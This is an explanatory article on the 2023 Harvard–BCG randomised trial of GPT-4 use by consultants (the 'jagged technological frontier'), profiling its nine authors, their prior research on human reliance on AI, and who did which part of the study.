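# The Researchers Behind the 2023 BCG "Jagged Frontier" Experiment

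## The 2023 experiment and its nine authors

In 2023, nine researchers ran a randomised trial of how OpenAI's GPT-4, then the most capable AI model available, changed the work of management consultants. The 758 participants all worked for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a global firm that accepts about 1% of its applicants. GPT-4 helped them do one set of tasks faster and better but made them more likely to get another task wrong. The researchers named the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly the "jagged technological frontier".

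They released their results on 18 September 2023 as a working paper, before a journal had reviewed them. The reviewed version, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026 and has the final figures.

Six of the nine authors were academics, from Harvard Business School, the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, MIT's Sloan School of Management and Warwick Business School in England. The other three worked for BCG, the firm under study. This mix is the main reason the authors' backgrounds matter. Outside scholars would have struggled to put several hundred working consultants through a controlled trial with part of their bonuses at stake. But the mix also meant that BCG helped run a study of its own consultants. BCG staff designed tasks and graded answers, and the firm collected the data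 that the authors then analysed. Harvard Business School funded the study, partly through its Digital Data Design Institute, which one of the authors, Karim Lakhani, had co-founded and chaired.

### How the experiment worked

About 7% of BCG's individual contributors, consultants who do project work without managing others, took part. Most were early in their careers, and a little over half had been at the firm for a year or less. The team preregistered the study, filing the design and the main planned analyses before the results were known.

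The researchers randomly assigned 385 people to a series of product-development tasks and the other 373 to a business case. Everyone first did a related task without AI, which gave the researchers a baseline for each person. They then randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The control group continued without AI. The "GPT only" group used GPT-4 on a company platform that resembled ChatGPT and logged every prompt and reply. The "GPT + overview" group had the same tool, plus videos and documents on how to prompt it.

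These 385 participants had to invent a shoe for an underserved market or sport and take it through to launch. The 18 tasks included proposing at least ten ideas, dividing the footwear market into segments, drafting a press release and writing a memo to inspire employees. The last task was to outline a 2,500-word magazine article. An executive at a large footwear company told the team that the sequence closely matched how the company develops its shoes. GPT-4 had given useful, high-quality answers to straightforward prompts in pretests, and the team labeled the tasks "inside the frontier".

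The study's one task "outside the frontier" was a case like those BCG sets in job interviews, and it went to the 373 consultants. They had to advise the chief executive of a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential to grow, using a spreadsheet of figures and a file of interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but reading it correctly required details from the interviews. GPT-4 tended to recommend the wrong brand even when given the instructions, the data and the interviews. The team had used several rounds of pretesting to develop a task that consultants would do well but the model would fail without a good deal of guidance.

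Participants who made an honest effort earned a credit that counts towards BCG's annual bonus. The bottom 5% of performers lost the credit, and supervisors heard about the top 20%.

### Results

| Measure | Control | GPT only | GPT + overview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside: quality of answers (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Inside: share of the 18 tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Inside: minutes taken to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
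| Outside: share with the correct answer | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Outside: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Outside: coherence of the written advice (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

Inside the frontier, consultants in the two GPT-4 groups together completed 12.2% more tasks than the control group and worked 25.1% faster. Nobody could leave early, so the team measured speed by how long each person took to reach the eighteenth task. Graders scored the quality of answers 29.9% above control in the GPT only group and 33.9% above control in the GPT + overview group.

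Quality is the least objective of these measures because it depends on graders' judgement. Three MBA students originally marked each answer, without knowing who had used AI. The team also had three product-design students with footwear experience mark all the answers, and they found larger gains than the MBA students had, of roughly 36% and 39%. The gains were smaller, at 11.7% and 14%, when design students rated the shoe ideas one at a time and only for creativity. Perhaps GPT-4 helped more with developing ideas and writing them up than with coming up with them.

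Weaker performers gained the most. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), a look back at the study by the HBS AI Institute (formerly the Digital Data Design Institute), reports that scores improved by 31% for people in the bottom half on the baseline task and 11% for those in the top half. These figures compare each half's baseline scores with its later scores with AI, and people who score low on one test tend to do somewhat better on the next regardless of what happens in between. That effect would widen the difference between the two halves' gains, but it could not produce the overall gain over the control group.

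The result reversed outside the frontier. About 84% of the control group picked the right brand, against 71% of the GPT only group and 60% of the GPT + overview group. On average, the two AI groups scored 19 percentage points below the control group. Dell'Acqua and colleagues write "19% less likely" in their abstract, but a 19-point drop from 84% is a relative fall of about 23%. The prompting lesson, which had slightly raised quality on the shoe tasks, seems to have reduced accuracy here. The evidence for this is thin, because if the lesson had no effect, a gap this large between the two AI groups would still occur by chance about one time in twelve.

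Graders who did not know the correct brand rated each recommendation for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, and scored the AI groups 18% and 25% higher than the control group. The advantage held among participants who had chosen the wrong brand, so a manager could not have relied on the quality of the writing to pick out the bad recommendations.

Because the team assigned access at random, the trial is good evidence that access to GPT-4 lowered accuracy on this case. It is weaker evidence about why accuracy fell, because the team did not vary how much consultants trusted the model. The HBS AI Institute attributes the lower accuracy to over-reliance, with consultants trusting the model's analysis and following it to the wrong conclusion. Consultants with GPT-4 spent 18% to 30% less time on the case than the control group did, which is consistent with that explanation.

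### The jagged frontier

The team concluded from these results that tasks a consultant would consider equally hard can differ in difficulty for AI. Some fall inside the frontier, where using AI improves the work, and others fall outside it, where using AI makes the work worse. Both kinds can occur in a single project, and a worker cannot tell which kind a task is by looking at it.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues give several reasons why the boundary is hard to see. Language models have abilities that their developers did not build in, and these grow quickly. The models' mistakes are plausible and fluent. Developers offered little guidance on how best to use the models, so people learned by trial and error and from one another in online forums. At the time, the models could generate ideas easily but had trouble with some basic arithmetic, nearly the opposite of what most people expect from a computer.

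The preregistration does not mention a jagged frontier or describe the tasks in detail. The team had used pretests to decide which task belonged on which side of the frontier before the experiment began, so the contrast was part of the design, but the concept is an interpretation rather than a preregistered hypothesis.

A more serious limit is that only one task lay outside the frontier, and the team designed it so that GPT-4 would make mistakes. The 19-point loss therefore shows that skilled, motivated professionals can do worse with AI than without it on a task similar to their usual work, but not how often that happens in an ordinary week.

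The figures also describe what consultants could do with the AI of spring 2023. Both AI groups used GPT-4 as it stood at the end of April 2023, and that model has long been superseded. The authors write that any given task may move inside the frontier when a new model comes out.

The word "jagged" has stayed in use longer than the model. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy advised users to look out for "jagged edges", and in a 2025 interview Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, spoke of "artificial jagged intelligence". Dell'Acqua and colleagues quote both men as evidence that industry has adopted the idea, although neither quoted passage mentions the study.

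### The nine authors

The three BCG authors worked on the study at the BCG Henderson Institute, the firm's internal think tank. Among the academics, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and Lakhani were at Harvard, and Hila Lifshitz had a Harvard affiliation alongside a post at Warwick. The table follows the order of names on the paper, which doesn't show who did which part of the work.

| Name | Post in 2023 | Training | Latest confirmed post |
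|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrizio Dell'Acqua | Researcher, Harvard Business School | PhD in management, Columbia; earlier degrees in economics | Postdoctoral researcher, Harvard Business School (spring 2026) |
| Edward McFowland III | Faculty member, Harvard Business School | PhD in information systems and management, Carnegie Mellon | Assistant professor, Harvard Business School (spring 2026) |
| Ethan Mollick | Faculty member, Wharton | PhD and MBA, MIT Sloan | Associate professor of management and co-director of Wharton Generative AI Labs (November 2026) |
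| Hila Lifshitz | Faculty member, Warwick Business School | Doctorate, Harvard Business School | Professor of management, Warwick Business School (spring 2026) |
| Katherine Kellogg | Faculty member, MIT Sloan | Not stated in the article | Professor of management and innovation, MIT Sloan (spring 2026) |
| Saran Rajendran | Project leader, BCG | Not stated in the article | Director at Palo Alto Networks (spring 2026) |
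| Lisa Krayer | Consultant, BCG | PhD in electrical engineering, University of Maryland | Principal, BCG (spring 2026) |
| François Candelon | Global director, BCG Henderson Institute | MSc, École Polytechnique; industrial economics, Paris-Dauphine | Partner, Seven2 (March 2026) |
| Karim Lakhani | Professor, Harvard Business School | PhD in management, MIT | Professor, Harvard Business School (2026) |

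The team is mostly management scholars. McFowland is the one member whose research develops machine-learning methods, particularly for spotting unusual patterns in data and working out cause and effect. Krayer came to consulting from photonics and optoelectronics, the study of light and of devices that convert it to or from electrical signals.

None of the six academics had moved to another school by spring 2026. Dell'Acqua's entry is the most likely to go out of date, because postdoctoral posts are temporary. A later source, Knowledge at Wharton's podcast *Coexisting With AI at Work and Beyond* (10 November 2026), introduces Mollick with the titles in the table.

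Two of the three BCG authors, by contrast, have left the firm, although the journal lists the Henderson Institute as their affiliation because they did the work there. Candelon left first. Seven2 (2024), a Paris private equity firm formerly called Apax Partners, announced in July 2024 that it had hired him as a partner to lead the team that tries to raise the value of the companies it owns. He had spent more than 30 years at BCG, where he looked after the telecoms sector, served as chief operating officer for Greater China and ran AI projects for technology and telecoms clients before taking over the Henderson Institute. He was still at Seven2 on 31 March 2026, when Seven2 (2026) appointed another former BCG partner, Francesco Carducci, to work with him on bringing AI into those companies. Candelon also remains connected to his former co-authors as an executive fellow at Harvard's institute.

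Rajendran moved to Palo Alto Networks, a cybersecurity company. His exact job there is unclear because the journal's biography lists him as director of AI strategy, while the HBS AI Institute's lists him as director of strategy and execution. Krayer is the only one of the three who remained at BCG, where her work covers how generative AI affects skills and training.

Lakhani holds the same professorship, but his institute, the Digital Data Design Institute, became the Harvard Business School (HBS) AI Institute in 2026. He is "Founding Chair" in the institute's *Karim R. Lakhani* and "Chair" elsewhere on its site, so it is uncertain whether he still runs the institute. The US National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), in *Dr. Karim R. Lakhani*, lists him as a director of the internet company Cloudflare and of VideaHealth, which makes AI software for dentists.

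Hila Lifshitz published for years as Hila Lifshitz-Assaf, and Warwick Business School still lists her under that name. She signed the 2026 article as Hila Lifshitz, the name also used on her Fortune contributor page.

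## What the authors had studied before the experiment

Four of the nine authors had published research on AI in organisations before 2023: Dell'Acqua, Lifshitz, Kellogg and Lakhani. Candelon had co-written business reports on the subject. McFowland, Mollick, Rajendran and Krayer had done little or no research on AI and work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* cites pre-2023 work by each of the first four and none by the other five.

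The AI systems in the earlier experiments and field studies predicted test scores, marked suspicious areas on medical scans, recommended how much stock to send to a shop or played a video game. None of them was a chatbot, but several of the studies dealt with whether people know when to follow an AI and when to overrule it, which also mattered in the BCG trial.

### The model behind "falling asleep at the wheel"

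The closest forerunner of the BCG trial is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a working paper from 2022, the year he finished his doctorate at Columbia. It compares workers who use a very good AI to drivers of self-driving cars, who stop watching the road because the cars so rarely need help. The paper includes a mathematical model of this behaviour and an experiment with recruiters.

In the model, a recruiter has to decide whether to hire a candidate, who is either good or bad. A machine supplies a signal *s* between 0 and 1, and its precision is a number *a*. When *a* = 1, good and bad candidates are equally likely to get any given signal, so the machine is useless. As *a* rises, good candidates' signals bunch up near 1 and bad candidates' near 0. If *p* is the share of good candidates overall, Bayes' rule gives the probability *P* that a candidate with signal *s* is good:

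*P* = *p s*^(*a*−1) / [*p s*^(*a*−1) + (1−*p*)(1−*s*)^(*a*−1)]

The recruiter can go along with the machine and be right with probability *P* or 1−*P*, whichever is larger. Or the recruiter can investigate, which always reveals the truth but takes an amount of effort *C* (less than half the value of a correct decision). Investigating is worthwhile only when the signal leaves enough doubt, meaning that *P* lies between *C* and 1−*C*.

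So as the machine becomes more precise, its advice is right more often, but the recruiter checks it less often. Joint accuracy is perfect at both extremes, because the recruiter investigates everybody when the machine is useless, and a perfect machine makes no mistakes. In between, the recruiter sometimes accepts bad advice, so a graph of joint accuracy against *a* is U-shaped.

The worked example below uses numbers that do not come from the paper. In it, half the candidates are good and *C* = 0.2.

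| Precision *a* | Machine alone | Share of candidates the recruiter investigates | Recruiter and machine together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 96% |
| 5 | 96.9% | 6% | 98.8% |

In the middle row, the odds are even and *a* = 2, so *P* equals *s* and every value of *s* is equally common. The recruiter accepts the machine's advice for the 40% of candidates whose signal is below 0.2 or above 0.8. That advice is wrong 10% of the time on average, so accepting it leads to 4 mistakes per 100 candidates.

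The recruiter in this example is acting sensibly. If we count a correct decision as 1 and subtract the recruiter's effort, the recruiter's average payoff rises from 0.80 to 0.84 to 0.98 as the machine improves. The employer, who doesn't put in that effort, is the one who loses out when accuracy dips.

Dell'Acqua assumes that effort always produces the right answer, which is why a person with a useless machine does as well as a person with a perfect one. He acknowledges that this is unrealistic, but argues that a weaker assumption would turn the U into a J and preserve the tension between precision and effort. The assumption also supports another result in the paper, that people who underrate an AI make better decisions with it. But if people can investigate and still get the answer wrong, distrust can also lead them to reject good advice.

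### The recruiter experiment

Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters through an online platform, all with at least a year's experience in recruitment. He paid them their own hourly rates, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, and decided whether to call each candidate for an interview. Dell'Acqua told them to judge only mathematical ability.

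That restriction meant each decision had a right answer. Dell'Acqua built the applications from the OECD's survey of adult skills, which tested working-age people in 24 countries. The recruiters saw details such as each person's education, and Dell'Acqua could check every decision against the person's actual maths score.

The study randomly assigned each recruiter to one of four groups. One had no AI, one had a "bad AI" that was right about 75% of the time, one had a "good AI" that was right about 85% of the time, and one had a "perfect prediction" that revealed the answer. The good and bad AIs came from an earlier study in which about 400 software engineers wrote programs to predict the same maths scores. The good AI was the most accurate of these programs, and the bad AI combined two middling ones.

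Recruiters knew roughly how accurate their AI was. They reviewed four applications without it and eight with it, getting feedback after each one, and then 32 more without feedback. The main results cover only those last 32 and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. In the table, the figures for the three AI groups are the average without AI plus Dell'Acqua's estimate of each AI's effect.

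| Measure | No AI | Bad AI | Good AI | Perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The groups differed most clearly in how long they spent on each application. Recruiters with the bad AI spent about ten seconds longer than recruiters with no AI, an increase of about 50%. Those with the good AI spent only 1.4 seconds less than the group with no AI, a difference that could easily be chance. So the bad AI seems to have made recruiters more careful, but there is little sign that the good AI made them less careful. This fits poorly with the model, in which recruiters without a useful AI investigate every applicant and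 any useful AI reduces their effort.

The evidence on accuracy is weaker. The bad AI group's share of correct decisions was one percentage point higher than the good AI group's, and a gap at least that large would appear about half the time even if AI quality made no difference. Dell'Acqua also preregistered a second measure, which runs from 1 (wrong with extreme confidence) to 10 (right with extreme confidence). The bad AI group scored higher on that measure too, but the difference is on the edge of statistical significance, with a *p*-value of 0.05 or 0.06 depending on the controls. Because the two groups got almost the same share of decisions right, most of that lead must come from how confident they were in their answers.

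Dell'Acqua attributes the bad AI's benefit mainly to experienced recruiters, whose accuracy it raised by 3.1 points, against 0.4 points for the less experienced. The perfect prediction helped the less experienced more, raising their accuracy by 16.8 points, against 10.9 for experienced recruiters. He suggests that experienced people are more inclined to think for themselves, which helps when the AI makes mistakes and hurts when it doesn't. This is plausible, but the recruiters rated their own experience, and the estimates are too imprecise to be confident of either gap.

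The unaided recruiters were right only 72.3% of the time, far below the 100% assumed in the model for a person who makes an effort.

### Did good AI make recruiters worse than no AI?

Mollick describes the experiment in *Co-Intelligence*, his book on living and working with AI. He writes that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with low-quality AI "or no AI at all". Jason Collins (2024) quotes the passage in his blog post *Human-AI collaboration* and compares the experiment's accuracy figures.

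The comparison with no AI is wrong. Recruiters with the good AI got 74.4% of decisions right, and those without AI got 72.3%. That difference could be due to chance, but it is in the opposite direction from Mollick's account, as is every other estimate of the good AI's effect on accuracy in Dell'Acqua's tables. The comparison with low-quality AI has some support, but only on the measure that accounts for confidence.

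Mollick also writes that recruiters with the better AI did not improve over time, while those with the worse AI did. Dell'Acqua makes a similar claim about the bad AI group in his abstract. But when he splits the 32 scored applications in half by order, the bad AI's advantage over no AI is 3.3 points in the first half and 3.1 in the second. The book also claims that good AI left recruiters less skilled in their own judgement, but the experiment could not measure such a loss because nobody went back to working without AI at the end.

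Collins is more interested in what the AI could have done alone. Accuracy was 85% with the good AI by itself and 74% when a recruiter made the final decision, because recruiters often overruled it. Collins concludes that employers should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That is nearly the opposite of the paper's advice that firms may want a lower-quality AI to keep their staff alert. The good AI alone would have been more accurate on this task than any recruiter working with an imperfect AI.

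He also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time. He worries partly about the instructions, which described the good AI as making "a few" mistakes and the bad AI as making "some", and the employer as "very pleased" with the first and "pleased" with the second. This makes it hard to know whether recruiters reacted to the percentages or to the wording. The practice round can't have helped much, because over eight applications the good AI would make about one mistake and the bad AI about two.

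The stronger version of the story is still repeated. In 2026 the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* described the results as "clear and striking" and reported that the bad AI group outperformed the good AI group, without mentioning how small the gap was. *The Cybernetic Teammate*, an article that Dell'Acqua co-wrote and published in June 2026, still lists the recruiter study as a working paper. The recruiter study is reasonable evidence that people look harder when they know an AI is unreliable, but poor evidence that a worse AI leads to better decisions. It also did not find that people with AI can do worse than people without it, as the BCG trial later did.

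### An automated teammate

Dell'Acqua's other main experiment from this period did find a loss compared with people working without AI, although for a different reason. *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2023) studied laboratory teams playing a cooperative game on a Nintendo Switch. Bruce Kogut, a professor at Columbia Business School, explained the set-up in a 2024 interview with Harvard Business Review.

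The researchers had 110 two-person teams play 12 rounds of a game in which players run around collecting ingredients for a recipe. Two teams played side by side as a "firm" and had to avoid bumping into each other. After six rounds, the game's built-in AI replaced one member of some teams. In solo play, the AI averaged 7.5 ingredients a round, compared with 6.4 for the human participants, and only 3% of them beat it.

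Even so, in the first round after the switch, teams with an AI member collected 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept both people. The gap halved over the next four rounds and had disappeared by the last round. Players with an AI partner were worse at anticipating one another's movements and collided more often. Performance fell most among weaker teams, while the most skilled teams did slightly better with the AI than before. In surveys, 84% of respondents said they preferred a human teammate, even though the whole team earned a bonus for playing well.

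When the interviewer objected that any new partner would disrupt a team, Kogut replied that the all-human teams playing next to an AI team also got worse in the first round, and that this accounted for half of the firms' total loss. This shows that the disruption spread, but not that an unfamiliar human would have caused less of it, because the teams he uses for comparison had no change of members. The quick recovery suggests that much of the loss came from getting used to a new arrangement.

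### Professionals who ignored or overruled AI

Lifshitz and Kellogg had studied the subject by observing and interviewing people in their workplaces. Such studies are poor at measuring the size of an effect, but they can show why people take or refuse advice. In most of the cases the two researchers observed, the problem was that professionals used AI too little.

*To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2022) is a ten-month study of 40 radiologists at a large US teaching hospital. The researchers spent more than 500 hours in three departments, watched over 1,000 diagnoses and did 33 interviews. Each department had an AI tool that gave results without reasons, and doctors looked at the results after forming their own opinions. In all three departments, the tool disagreed with the doctor more often than not.

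Only the doctors looking for lung cancer regularly used the AI's findings. They zoomed in on the area it had marked, changed the contrast, looked at older scans and tried to work out why its result differed from theirs, and they often changed their minds. Breast cancer specialists mostly glanced at the AI's marks and dismissed them. Each assessed over 100 patients a day, averaging under three minutes per case, and years of unexplained false alarms had convinced them that the tool wasn't worth the time. The doctors estimating the age of children's bones didn't examine the tool's results closely either. The researchers call both cases unengaged "augmentation", a term for either ignoring an AI or accepting its answer without much thought.

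This account of effort differs from Dell'Acqua's model. The lung specialists put in extra work because they valued the tool, while the breast specialists saved effort by distrusting it. The researchers could not tell which doctors were right because they did not have full records of what later happened to the patients.

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied how managers at the same hospital choose AI tools. The researchers observed 23 medically trained managers assessing five tools over 11 months. They sat in on 31 evaluation meetings, according to Lifshitz's account in the Smith School of Business' *With AI Its Still a Buyer Beware World*. All five tools had high accuracy scores, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them.

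The managers eventually traced the problem to the "ground truth", the expert answers that developers use to train and evaluate a tool. When radiologists estimate bone age from an X-ray, for example, no test can settle who is right, and the same radiologist may read the same X-ray differently on another day. A tool that matches these answers reproduces the experts' opinions but lacks the checks and background knowledge they use to deal with their own uncertainty. Dell'Acqua had avoided this difficulty by choosing a task where answers could be checked against test scores, which few professional tasks have.

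Kellogg has studied similar resistance in business. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-Making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment at a fashion company. Brown identifies the company as Tapestry, the owner of Coach and Kate Spade, in an MIT Sloan article, *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. The participants were employees who decide how many of each product to send to each shop. For half of their decisions, they had advice from a simple formula, a weighted average of the past three weeks' sales. For the other half, they had advice from a machine-learning model whose workings they could not follow, which used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions and holidays.

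Staff were more likely to accept the advice of the opaque model than that of the formula they could understand. Overruling the formula led to more items out of stock and lower sales, even where the two algorithms were about equally good. In 31 interviews with 14 employees, the researchers found that people made up explanations for the formula's surprising recommendations and then rejected the recommendations, which the paper calls "overconfident troubleshooting". However, the employees also knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the opaque model, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being able to see how an algorithm works. The researchers think both factors mattered.

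Kellogg had also written about what employers want from such systems. In *Algorithms at Work* (2020), a review of other people's research, Kellogg, Valentine and Christin argue that most work in management and economics had treated algorithms as a way to make better decisions and had neglected their use in controlling staff. They list six methods of control. Employers can direct workers by restricting what they see or recommending what they do, evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and discipline them by replacing or rewarding them. Workers push back, individually or together, through what Kellogg and her co-authors call "algoactivism", which ranges from quiet workarounds to lawsuits.

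On this view, a worker may ignore an algorithm for reasons other than misjudging its accuracy. The recruiter and retail experiments barely addressed that possibility.

### Open innovation, statistics and entrepreneurship

Lakhani was the most senior academic on the team and had spent much of his career on open innovation, in which an organisation puts its problems to outsiders, often through a contest with prizes. He ran contests and experiments with partners that included NASA and Harvard Medical School. In one field experiment, published in 2016 as *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Lakhani and three colleagues had 142 researchers score 15 medical research proposals. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise and to very novel ones. Lifshitz had also studied open innovation, looking at how NASA's scientists and engineers reacted when the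 agency opened their problems to the public.

Karim Lakhani's main work on AI before 2023 was *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020), a book he wrote with his Harvard colleague Marco Iansiti. They argue that a company can grow much faster when software makes its routine decisions, because it no longer needs more staff for every additional customer. The book is about strategy and contains little about how individuals use AI to do tasks.

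McFowland's contribution to the field was statistical. An experiment's average result can hide the fact that a treatment helps some people and harms others. Researchers usually check for this by comparing a few groups chosen in advance, as Dell'Acqua did with experienced and inexperienced recruiters. McFowland and his co-authors developed methods that search many combinations of characteristics for the group the treatment affected most, while accounting for the fact that such a wide search will always find some apparent effect by chance. The methods apply to any randomised trial, and McFowland had not specialised in AI at work.

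Mollick was known for research on start-ups, especially crowdfunding, and for building games and simulations to teach business. He had done little research on AI and work, but he quickly took up ChatGPT after OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Within about two weeks, he had written *ChatGPT Is a Tipping Point for AI* for Harvard Business Review, arguing that AI had become useful for a wide range of ordinary writing and programming. By then he and Lilach Mollick had also published a paper of classroom assignments that used chatbots. These early reactions and practical suggestions were not based on a trial.

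Of the three BCG authors, only Candelon had a record of publishing on AI. He co-wrote annual reports by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review based on surveys of managers around the world. The 2020 report found that only about one company in ten was getting significant financial benefits from AI. Such surveys rely on managers' accounts of their own companies and can't establish whether AI caused the benefits. Krayer's doctorate was in photonics, and Rajendran's background was in consulting.

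## How the BCG collaboration began and who did what

In early 2024, Karim Lakhani and François Candelon together gave the fullest account of the study's origins in *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, an episode of CXOTalk, an online interview programme about business technology. Candelon, then head of the BCG Henderson Institute, had brought his team to Lakhani's Harvard office to discuss how generative AI would affect knowledge workers. Lakhani had worked at BCG for a few years but had not met Candelon. Over several conversations, they concluded that many companies were adopting the tools but nobody was studying the effects scientifically.

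They decided to run a field experiment inside BCG. Lakhani had about 18 years of experience with such experiments, and BCG could supply consultants, realistic tasks and access to GPT-4.

### From January to September 2023

Lakhani doesn't date the office meeting. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that the researchers started work in January 2023. That must refer to early talks and planning, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until mid-March. The team got access to GPT-4 in April and May through OpenAI's API, which lets companies build the model into their own software. BCG staff then built the chat platform that the participants used.

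BCG's chief executive recruited volunteers with an email that the researchers had helped to edit. Of the 852 consultants who filled in an enrolment survey, 758 (89%) finished the experiment. According to the 2023 working-paper version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, the survey covered personality, creativity and reading habits, including how well people knew AI characters in fiction. The researchers used some of the answers to make the groups comparable in gender, office location, time at BCG, openness to innovation and share of native English speakers.

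The volunteers did the tasks in May or June, about a month after the survey, each in one five-hour session. The chief executive's email therefore probably went out around April. The working paper dates the experiment to spring 2023 and the journal article mentions June, and both fit the session dates.

The team analysed the results over the summer and released the first working paper on 18 September, about eight months after the start date VentureBeat reported. A version dated 22 September followed.

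### How the pretests changed the study

Before the main experiment, the team tested the tasks on BCG consultants. GPT-4 helped so much with product development that the researchers looked for a task that people could not solve by pasting the instructions into the model. That task became the business case. Lakhani said on CXOTalk that the team discovered GPT-4's unevenness during this early work and designed the study around it. The idea behind the jagged frontier therefore probably predates the main experiment, although the preregistration does not include it.

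A consultant's remark during the pretests also changed who was on the team. Lakhani and his colleagues had planned a purely quantitative study. Then Dell'Acqua told him about a consultant who had spent two hours on a task without ChatGPT and 20 minutes with it. The consultant said it felt like "junk food". Lakhani, who calls himself a techno-optimist, was stunned that a skilled professional could feel that way about saving so much time, and he phoned Candelon to ask what was going on.

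He says this led the team to bring in Hila Lifshitz and Katherine Kellogg, experts in using interviews to understand how people experience their work. The story relies on one remark that Lakhani heard second-hand, and some of the time saved may have come from doing the same task twice. But it plausibly explains why the two joined, since both had already studied how professionals react to AI.

Lakhani said a team led by Kellogg and Lifshitz interviewed more than 500 consultants, or about two-thirds of the participants. Candelon said in the same conversation that they had interviewed every participant. Lakhani's figure is more specific and fits better with the "hundreds of interviews" that Mollick mentioned when the working paper came out. In its article about the experiment, BCG thanks Lebo Nthoiwa, Patrick Healy, Saud Almutairi and Steven Randazzo for doing interviews. None of the four is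 among the paper's nine authors, so Kellogg and Lifshitz seem to have directed much of the interviewing rather than done it all themselves.

Lakhani and Candelon emphasized different reactions among the consultants. Candelon was most surprised by how readily they embraced the technology, and said they felt "augmented, not threatened". Lakhani stressed that reactions varied and that some people feared for their jobs, or for the value of skills they had spent years acquiring. BCG's article is closer to Candelon's view, but also reports that roughly 70% of a sample of interviewees thought heavy use of GPT-4 might weaken their creativity over time.

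### Centaurs, cyborgs and the jagged frontier

Mollick supplied the names "centaur" and "cyborg" for two ways the consultants used GPT-4, which the team reconstructed from the platform's logs. Lakhani remembers Mollick making the comparison on a conference call while the team was trying to make sense of the patterns. Centaurs divided the work between themselves and the AI, while cyborgs worked with it throughout, for example by starting a sentence and letting the AI finish it.

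Mollick applied the existing words "centaur" and "cyborg" to a new setting. The working paper "Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier" notes that the chess champion Garry Kasparov had used "centaur" for people and computers playing together, and that Clynes and Kline proposed "cyborg" in 1960.

The team identified the two patterns by studying people who had used GPT-4 and still solved the business case. People who failed might have worked in the same ways, so the team could not tell from this whether either approach made success more likely. The team wrote in 2023 that it was still investigating the effect on performance. A few months later, Candelon told CXOTalk that centaurs had done better because they gave the AI only subtasks it was good at. The 2026 article leaves out both labels and refers readers to a separate paper.

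It is less clear who thought of "jagged frontier". In Sana Labs' interview *Ethan Mollick*, Mollick says the idea was also his co-authors' and that he doesn't want to take all the credit. The 2026 article lists five people who led or contributed to the paper's framing, but the list doesn't show who first used the phrase.

Karpathy's similar phrase, "jagged intelligence", may have come from the study. On 25 July 2024, Karpathy presented "jagged intelligence" as his own term. Mollick replied three minutes later with a link to the working paper, and Karpathy answered that he was now doubting himself and "maybe" had come across it. O'Toole (2026), who reproduces the exchange in *Phrase*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, concludes that the paper probably inspired the phrase. Karpathy's answer makes that possible, but he evidently didn't remember.

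### What each author did

The 2026 version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* includes a statement of who did what.

| Author | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Dell'Acqua and Lakhani | Established the collaboration, designed the experiment and oversaw it; led the analysis, framing and writing |
| McFowland | Helped to construct the variables and contributed to all the analyses |
| Mollick | Contributed to the design, the prompt training and the framing |
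| Lifshitz and Kellogg | Led the qualitative research and contributed to the framing |
| Candelon | Played a major part in starting the collaboration; also shared the work listed for Krayer and Rajendran |
| Krayer and Rajendran | Arranged access to BCG, helped to carry out the experiment and supported some of the analyses |

All nine also contributed to the experimental design and to revisions of the manuscript. The order of names on the paper is a poor guide to these roles, since Lakhani is listed last but has the same contributions as Dell'Acqua, who is listed first. These contributions are self-reported, but other accounts agree with the main points. VentureBeat calls Dell'Acqua the lead author and describes Candelon as responsible for running the experiment on BCG's side. On CXOTalk, Lakhani named Rajendran and Krayer as the BCG colleagues who worked with the academics. Neither source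 distinguishes Rajendran's work from Krayer's.

McFowland's work on the variables would have involved turning answers, marks and computer records into measures the team could compare, which fits his background in statistics.

Mollick contributed to the prompt training for the GPT + overview group, which BCG describes as a crash course of about 30 minutes. Participants heard about good practice, saw an example and then practised with GPT-4 on the baseline task they had just finished. Those about to do the business case also saw GPT-4 fail at a reasoning problem and were warned not to rely on it heavily for such work. BCG wondered whether the training had made them overconfident and so less accurate on the case, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

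The authors also thank 25 research assistants, as well as Kevin Dai, who helped with data and charts.

### Who designed the study?

BCG and the academics give different accounts of who designed the experiment. BCG wrote, "We designed the study with input from" the six academics. In the working paper, the authors write that they "advised" BCG on designing, developing and executing the experiments. According to the 2026 article's contribution statement, Dell'Acqua and Lakhani designed and oversaw the experiment, but the main text still describes the authors as "advising" BCG.

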